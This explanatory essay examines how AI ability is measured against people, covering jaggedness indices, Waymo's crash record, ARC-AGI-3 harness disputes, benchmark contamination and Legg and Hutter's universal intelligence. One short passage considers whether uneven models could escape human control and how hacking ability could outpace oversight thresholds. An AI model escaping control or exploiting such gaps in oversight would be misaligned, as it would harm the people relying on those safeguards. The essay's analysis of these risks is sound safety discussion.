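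The trap in Brynjolfsson's title is that workers replaced by machines lose their wages and then their influence, which leaves them badly placed to demand a different policy. Workers whose skills a machine complements are still needed, so they can bargain for a share of what it produces. He thinks incentives already favour replacement. Researchers want to match a human benchmark, managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign the business, and the US taxes labour more heavily than capital.

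*The Turing Transformation* (2023), by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, gives the best reply. It argues that developers can't sort technologies into those that replace people and those that help them, because the same machine often does both to different people. Satellite navigation automated the hardest part of a London taxi driver's job, knowing the streets. It replaced the veteran drivers' skill, but it also let many people who had lacked only that skill drive passengers for a living. A machine that imitates a scarce and well-paid skill may therefore help more workers than it hurts, even if its developers aimed only to imitate the skill.

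This is a strong answer to the claim that human targets are bad for workers, but it depends on the machine having only one skill. An AI that could drive as well as navigate would not have helped the new drivers. Mazeika and colleagues expect something closer to that. When calculators replaced human computers, they retrained for work that calculators couldn't do, but an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably be general enough to take the new jobs too.

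The reply also doesn't address Brynjolfsson's point about new kinds of work. Every task in GDPval and every project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a product that a person has already made, because the graders need something to compare the AI's version with. A developer therefore gets no credit on either test for teaching a model to do something that no freelancer has ever sold.

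## What does "human-level" mean when abilities are uneven?

Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, while Epoch's staff found that it fell short of the standard for an employee. Both may be right, because a model can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, which AI researchers call jaggedness. In April 2025, Mollick had already described OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He granted that a calculator is also superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others, but he thought these models were different because they could do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody had trained them for.

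### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024) gives an example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s, but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

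Moravec's explanation was that natural selection had a very long time to improve sight and movement, so people do both without effort and underestimate how hard they are. He believed abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seemed difficult only because people are still bad at it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, and tasks come in all four combinations:

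| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring the brightness of an image | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

Nobody celebrates a program that measures brightness, because the task is easy for both people and machines. Serious researchers rarely discuss predicting stock prices, because they make so little progress on it. That leaves tasks like soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and web search, which is the reverse. Looking only at such tasks makes it seem as though whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

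This is a good objection to using the paradox to predict what AI will do next. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. But jaggedness requires only the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Narayanan's table supports that claim, since it includes all four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI.

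The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment on management consultants who used AI, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier". According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar. The paper adds that a model can be just as uneven between single questions, answering one correctly and then confidently getting a nearly identical one wrong. Users cannot easily see these weak spots, so they may trust the model where it fails.

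### Putting a number on unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a jaggedness index in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, where Morris also led the work on levels of AGI.

To calculate the index, examiners first choose a list of tasks. They could base it on psychologists' lists of abilities, practical skills such as coding, or what people use AI for. A short list can hide a system's strengths and weaknesses, but a long one is unwieldy. One European list of skills has about 14,000 entries.

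For each task, the examiners then compare the model's score, *x*, with the average human score, *μ*. They divide the difference by the human standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A *z* of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model did better than about 84% of people. Examiners then clip *z* to the range from −*C* to *C*. With *C* = 3, a *z* of 8 becomes 3 and a *z* of −5 becomes −3.

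The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the model's clipped scores across all *n* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

*J* = √{[(*z*₁ − *z̄*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *z̄*)²] / *n*}

A model that outperforms people by the same margin on every task has a *J* of 0, and so does one that always trails them by the same margin. The index therefore measures how uneven a model's abilities are relative to people's, but not their overall level.

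Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. On the 2025 AIME, a 15-problem mathematics contest, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics score | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics *z* | 1.99 | 2.29 |
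| Visual reasoning score | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning *z* | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average *z* | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| *J* | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, −1.02 and 1.99, are about 3.0 apart, so its *J* is 1.50.

Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as human-level on these two tests depends on how the scores are combined. Its average score is about half a standard deviation above the human average, but its visual reasoning is worse than about 85% of people's. Morris and colleagues write that a system can be human-level on average without being human-like. They think a system's weakest abilities should determine its level of AGI, and they propose the index as a companion measure.

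### People are uneven too

No single person is equally good at everything. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a model with the average of many people, and call the model smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as that average. By this measure, an individual person can also have a high *J*.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and two abilities have a correlation of 0.3 in the population, close to the figure for digit span and the n-back task in Hou and colleagues' human data. A typical person would then have a *J* of about 0.5 on a two-task index. About one person in eight would be more jagged than Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 90 would be more jagged than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two tasks are too few to show that either model is uneven in a way that no person is.

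The stronger reason for treating machines differently is that an employer or a teacher knows roughly what to expect from a person. Someone who can solve contest mathematics can almost certainly remember a conversation from yesterday, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. People also have different weaknesses, so colleagues can often cover for one another, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses.

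### Which humans, and how high a peak?

The two human averages in the example come from different populations. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics group as experts, but not the visual-reasoning group. High-school students qualify for the AIME, the mathematics test, by doing well in an earlier contest. A *z* of 0 therefore means matching a strong mathematics student on the AIME, but someone closer to an ordinary person on the visual-reasoning test.

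The choice of comparison group changes the result. Suppose ordinary adults were the comparison group and averaged 1 out of 15 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics *z* would then be 12.2, which clipping would reduce to 3, and its measured jaggedness, *J*, would rise by about a third, from 1.50 to 2.01.

Clipping also discards the size of superhuman peaks. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 1 below them in visual reasoning. Its clipped scores are 3 and −1, and its *J* is 2. If its successor is 40 standard deviations above people in mathematics and level with them in visual reasoning, its clipped scores are 3 and 0, and its *J* is 1.5. The successor counts as smoother on the index, although the gap between the two abilities has grown from 5 standard deviations to 40.

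Morris and colleagues accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th, or using a method based on medians, which is less affected by outliers. For the same reason, the median method could hide a single extremely strong ability.

### Jagged compared with what?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" because a model looks jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. Measured against a typical AI system, people would look jagged.

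Many AI systems' abilities might then look fairly even. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several systems and found that the systems had broadly the same strengths and weaknesses, but at different overall levels. Language, social cognition, and knowledge of facts and meanings were among the strongest abilities. The weakest included planning actions and object permanence, the understanding babies acquire that things still exist when out of sight.

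Comparing machines with humans is still reasonable, because people have to decide what to hand over to a machine and need to know where it will fail them unexpectedly. But a human standard cannot measure abilities that have no human counterpart. If nobody can do a task, the human average and standard deviation are both zero, so calculating *z* means dividing by zero. Clipping avoids an infinite result by giving the model the maximum score, even if it does the task badly.

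A more likely problem is that the list omits the task. Morris and colleagues warn that a list of human mental abilities may lead examiners to overlook important non-human skills. For example, GPTZero could pick out AI-written chats from statistical patterns that the human judges had missed, a skill that no list of human abilities would have included. Machines can also do a familiar task by an unfamiliar method, which raises the separate question of whether the ability is real.

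### Research assistants at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

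The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. In October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate fell by 11 percentage points when task length doubled, but it differed by 54 points between the two kinds of work, a gap that a time horizon would not show.

These figures alone do not show that the agents are jagged in Morris and colleagues' sense, because they include no success rates for people. If OpenAI's engineers also failed far more often at serving code than at monitoring, the agents would have the same weakness as the engineers. The figures are still useful to a manager at OpenAI, who can leave an agent to watch a training run overnight but has to check its serving code.

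### Safer drivers that enter closed roads

Waymo's driverless cars show that performance can be uneven even within a single skill. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse.

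An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin, and the two studies counted different kinds of crash. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

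On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway that was closed for construction near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing. It had already made corrections after similar incidents in May.

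The crash figures and the ban can both be justified, because an average over millions of miles contains very little information about rare situations. Suppose one mile in 100,000 goes through a construction closure, and Waymo's cars crashed there at 50 times the average human rate. If they had 82% fewer crashes than human drivers everywhere else, they would still have about 82% fewer overall.

A weakness like this may also be more dangerous in a machine than in a person. When a person misreads a row of traffic cones, usually because they are tired or distracted, the next driver will probably notice the cones. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant software changes also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the crash record. An update could remove a weakness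 or introduce one, and data from miles driven before the update would not show which.

### Danger before the average reaches human level

If abilities improve unevenly, a system can gain a dangerous ability long before it is human-level overall. Suppose a model is 2.5 standard deviations above the average skilled adult at hacking and 0.5 below at each of nine other abilities. It hacks better than 99% of skilled adults, but its average across all ten abilities is −0.2. If the nine weaker abilities each improved by 0.1 standard deviations a year and hacking stayed the same, a government that planned to act when the average reached human level would act more than two years later. If it waited for every ability to reach human level, it would act after five years.

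AI companies' own safety rules partly avoid this mistake by setting separate thresholds for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons. But these thresholds cover only the dangers somebody thought of, and Morris and colleagues recommend also tracking a model's general level of ability. They argue that a serious attack rarely depends on a single skill. Someone planning a biological attack needs reasoning, specialist knowledge and practical planning, so a model that excels at only one of these might not be enough.

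A model with very uneven abilities may be less likely to escape human control, because it needs people to do whatever it cannot. But the risk of misuse may still be high, since a criminal who uses the model can supply the abilities it lacks. That risk depends more on the model's strongest abilities than on its weak points.

Uneven abilities can also speed up AI research before any system is generally human-level. Morris and colleagues point out that engineering holds up much of this research. A model that is good at coding could remove that obstacle even if it had few original ideas. In September, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Its chief scientist also warned then that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. At the time, OpenAI's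 agents still failed three-quarters of the tasks that involved serving code.

### Are the profiles smoothing out?

Morris and colleagues expect AI abilities to remain uneven, but they acknowledge that the unevenness may be limited to one stage of development, and that a sufficiently advanced system might learn whatever it was still bad at.

Some evidence suggests that models' abilities are becoming more even. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, *J* fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because visual reasoning improved much more than mathematics. Winning scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also rose steeply within a year. Computer vision went through a similar change in the 2010s. Developers have an incentive to work on their models' most embarrassing weaknesses, so known gaps should tend to close.

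The fall in *J* is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum score on one of them, AIME. Its *z* there was 1.99, and a perfect score gives only 2.50. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had solved every problem, its *J* would have fallen to about 1.01. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a *J* of 0.47, even if its abilities still differed in ways the tests were too easy to measure.

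OpenAI's figures are ambiguous too. From March to October, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The rate for longer tasks rose more in proportion, but the gap between the two rates grew slightly, from 10 percentage points to 11. EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

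Some weaknesses have lasted longer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) found that such research was still challenging for leading agents. The paper describes its findings as tentative and acknowledges that its research team is known for a particular position in the debate over rapid self-improvement.

Developers might also reduce the unevenness by combining models, so that one model's strengths make up for another's weaknesses. This works best when the models fail at different things. If most systems have roughly the same profile, as the study of eight abilities suggests, combining them will still leave the weaknesses they all share. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) explores combining models to generate scientific ideas, and notes that systematic study of jaggedness is still at an early stage.

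AI with more even abilities would be easier to predict, but not necessarily safer. Morris and colleagues suggest that uneven systems tend to complement workers, who remain valuable wherever the machine is weak, while an even system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. Similarly, a model that can find a security flaw but cannot plan an attack needs a person to organise the rest of the hack until its planning improves enough.

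## When is a machine's different way of solving a problem a real ability?

Every strength or weakness in a model's profile comes from a test score, which can understate or overstate an ability. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, while one who knows nothing may pass by cheating. Psychologists therefore distinguish competence from performance. For experiments, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

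Psychologists who study people worry both about subjects who pass a test without the ability it measures and about subjects who have the ability but fail. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models worry mostly about the first problem, probably from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphic error. They describe two forms of anthropocentric error that they think the field has neglected. *Auxiliary oversight* is missing an ability because something incidental kept the model from showing it, and *mechanistic chauvinism* is dismissing an ability because the model's method differs from the human one.

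### Failures with an incidental cause

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model can tell that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied". They can show the model both sentences and ask which is better, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Hu and Frank compared these methods in 2024 and found that the probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from applying it, so a model can answer wrongly even when it has the ability the researchers meant to test.

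Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. In a 2022 study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant subject. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

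A model may also fail because it is allowed too little computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state as many times as researchers allow. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. Without any retraining, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more.

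The idea needs limits, because otherwise a developer could blame every failure on something incidental. Millière and Rathkopf count an obstacle as auxiliary only if it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. The grammar question meets both conditions, but the second is much harder to apply to an ability as broad as learning.

### Games without instructions

That difficulty came up in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, built it to compare how efficiently people and machines learn something new.

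*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells on each turn and makes one move, by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. The player has to find out what the moves do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. Players learn the basic idea in an easy first level and have to combine what they have learned in later ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go", so that general knowledge would not help.

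The score compares the machine's moves with people's. For each level that the machine completes, it is:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of moves the machine made and *h* is the human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. With a baseline of 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A machine that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a limit. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A machine that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%, for the game. If it took twice as many moves on those levels, it would score 10%.

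ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the baseline came from 458 members of the public, whom the foundation paid to play in a testing centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people had finished every level.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the sense that at least one person solved each one. But in its data for the 25 public games, people finished all the levels in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on those games. A machine that scores 100% has therefore done far better than a typical member of the public.

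### One model, two scores

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from a set of 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps a model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

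| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the "max" run with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

On one reading, the Standard harness hid an ability that Astra already had. OpenAI made this argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

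In its original setup, Sol was like a person with amnesia who had to reread a few notes before every move. ARC Prize's human testers could remember their earlier moves, so the Provider Adapter comes closer to the conditions under which people played. The adapter also contains no information about the games, so Astra had to work out for itself anything it remembered about them.

The other reading is that the Provider Adapter measured a different system. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, not the model that OpenAI sells. 吴 (2026), in the Chinese commentary *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, accepts both scores as real but says that 62.7% is closer to the model's own ability. This reading is strongest if choosing what to remember is part of learning. A player exploring an unfamiliar game must decide which discoveries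 to keep, and software that preserves or condenses the record makes that easier. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

The 99.9% score seems the better measure of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, because nobody would test a person's reasoning by wiping their memory after every move. The 62.7% score measures how well Astra does when it has to rely on its own notes. That ability matters to customers whose software works like the Standard harness, but it is narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

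One row of the table does not quite fit OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the Provider Adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Condensing the history may contribute more to the gain than keeping the reasoning, or the model may still reason to some extent at that setting. Researchers could test this by turning on each feature separately.

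### How much help is too much?

The argument for the Provider Adapter does not extend to every harness. In another ARC Prize trial, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze-like game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would go. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

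In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan moves. Two Claude models reached about 99% this way without retraining. This is good evidence that the models could carry out such a procedure, but the engineers had supplied it. The score also comes from the public games, which anyone can study, and when a game's result was weak, the team reran it on a stronger model and kept the better score.

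Chollet rules out harnesses that people made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible because it separates help with remembering from help with the puzzle. It doesn't make scores from different companies' settings comparable, as Chollet acknowledges.

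Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web, which admits it made the same comparison, points out that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

The choice of harness can change which model comes first. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-6.2 Astra has 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, presumably with each company's own settings. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2% to 70.3% on the Standard harness.

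### Right answers without the ability

Evaluators should be as suspicious of high scores as of low ones. A model may have seen the questions in training, or learned a shortcut that works only on familiar kinds of questions. Tests designed for people rarely guard against either problem.

ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles inflated scores on its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Models could not memorise the answers, because every puzzle is different and the official test puzzles are private. But a developer can use a model to generate and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. After training on millions of these puzzles, a model may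 already be familiar with the kind of puzzle in the test.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that something like this happened. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and never mentioned the benchmark or its colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. This does not show how much that exposure raised its score, since a model could know the colour code and still solve each puzzle from scratch.

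Changing the questions gives stronger evidence. For a test it reported in 2026, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses with the same model on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

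*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on the games the builders had seen does not carry over to new ones. Its two examples, TR87 and BP35, don't support that conclusion well. TR87 was not one of the three games the builders had worked on, so the harness helped with at least one game that was new to them. BP35 is also among the hardest public games for people, with 2 of 14 testers finishing it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The results show that a nearly perfect score on one game is a poor guide to the score on another.

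Researchers have used letter puzzles to test whether models can reason by analogy. In one puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins Q, D, M, A, T, for example, the same rule changes QDM to QDT. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

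Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People have to count too, but they can look back at the list. On their account, the lower scores are another case of auxiliary oversight. Testing the counting separately would help settle this, because a model that can count along a shuffled alphabet but still fails the puzzle has a problem with analogy.

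A model that scores lower on altered test questions may have used a shortcut on the originals, or the altered questions may simply be harder. Researchers can check by giving both versions to people. Suppose the model's score falls from 90% to 60%. If people's scores also fall, from 80% to 50%, the altered questions are probably harder for everyone. If people still score 80%, the model was probably relying on something that the change removed.

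### Adding on a clock face

A model that passes every variation may still work in a way that no person would. Millière and Rathkopf use addition to explain why this should not count against it. A system with a general procedure for adding numbers can add, even if its procedure is different from ours. Looking up sums in a giant table, much as Block's machine looks up replies, is not enough, because the system would fail on any sum that is not in the table.

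Neel Nanda and colleagues found such a procedure in 2022 by examining a small neural network that they had trained on modular addition. This is the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person would add 9 and 5 to get 14 and take away 12. The network instead treats numbers as angles and combines their sines and cosines, using identities such as:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

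On a twelve-hour dial, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. Children don't learn to add with trigonometry, but the method is exact and works for sums that the network never saw in training.

The network's scores could have been misread in both ways during training. It first memorised the sums in its training set, so it would have done well on a test that reused them without having the ability being tested. It later developed the general method, but the memorised answers kept interfering until further training removed them. A test with new sums during that period would have underrated a method the network already had.

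This tiny network did only one task, so it does not show how Astra adds. Later work found that even a fully trained network can contain several methods for the same task, which may interfere with one another. Researchers who look inside a network can also be misled, because they can decode what looks like a mechanism when it contributes little to the network's answers. They can check by disabling the supposed mechanism and seeing whether the answers change.

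Outsiders studying how Astra solves problems have to rely on what it writes down. ARC Prize found that it turned games into its own compact notation, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 did something similar, working out equations for reflections. Most people presumably don't play this way. Discounting the scores for that reason would be mechanistic chauvinism, particularly since the method worked across dozens of unpublished games.

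The notes are only partial evidence of how Astra reasons, because ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning behind them. Notes from the Standard harness are more informative. In that harness the model loses its private reasoning and depends on its notes, so it probably uses the notation to reason.

### Results or method?

A fair comparison has to start from a clear claim. A claim about results, such as "Astra needs fewer moves than people", needs different evidence from a claim about method, such as "Astra learns the way people do".

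Burnell and colleagues' rule about equal conditions applies to the claim about results, but it is hard to follow in practice. ARC Prize gave people and models the same prompt and the same information about the available moves, but people saw coloured pictures while models received grids of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on the benchmark depend on perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* had ruled out perception as the limiting factor because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% through the same interface. The Duke harness weakens that inference, because it let the model use code to extract and transform information from earlier turns, which may have helped it perceive the game as well as plan.

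One test would be to give people a game as 4,096 digits and letters instead of a picture. They would probably do much worse if they had to find a moving object among the characters than if they could see it, but nobody would conclude that they were worse at learning games.

A claim about results should also specify which resource was counted. The benchmark counts moves but not the time a machine spends thinking between them. Astra uses moves more efficiently than people do, but it costs much more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

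The number of moves alone can't establish how a player solved a game, because a player who understood the rules early and played carefully may take as many moves as one who guessed well. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats the ARC benchmarks as diagnostic tools rather than definitions of reasoning, and notes that records of human play can reveal people's strategies, their failures and when they revise their ideas. ARC Prize has published 342 such records for the public games, so researchers can check whether a model gets stuck where people do and revises its approach after the same kind of surprise.

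A company that only wants a job done may not care whether a model uses a shortcut or a general method. The difference matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model with a task that no benchmark covers, because both can produce the same score until the task changes.

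## Can intelligence be measured without a human yardstick?

A measure of intelligence that left people out would need another way to choose tasks and decide how much each counts. The best-known proposal, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), condenses some 70 earlier definitions of intelligence into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expresses it as a formula.

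### Adding up every possible environment

In this framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing keys. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The rewards convey the goal, much as treats do for a dog, so nobody has to explain it.

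The agent's score is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string almost always has high complexity.

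Legg and Hutter need to weight environments because an infinite number of them cannot all count equally. They give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose only two environments exist. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The second is chess. Suppose also that their shortest programs take 3 and 6 bits, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. (Real programs would be much longer.)

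| | Reward in the alternating game | Reward in chess | Score if chess takes 6 bits and the other game 3 | Score if chess takes 3 bits and the other game 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.114 | 0.027 |
| Chess specialist | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.041 | 0.128 |

The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/64, or 0.114. The specialist, which plays perfect chess, scores only 0.041. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. They say they don't know how a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

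### The reference machine

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because being sure of *K* requires knowing whether any shorter program would eventually produce the environment. No general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests avoiding this problem by favouring environments that a computer can generate quickly over those with short descriptions.

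The weights also heavily favor simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, but together they contribute almost nothing to an agent's score. An agent could therefore improve enormously at complicated tasks and barely raise its score.

A more awkward problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in theory on the "reference machine" that runs it. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 3 bits and the alternating game 6. Neither agent has changed, but the specialist now scores almost five times as high as the learner, as the last column of the table shows.

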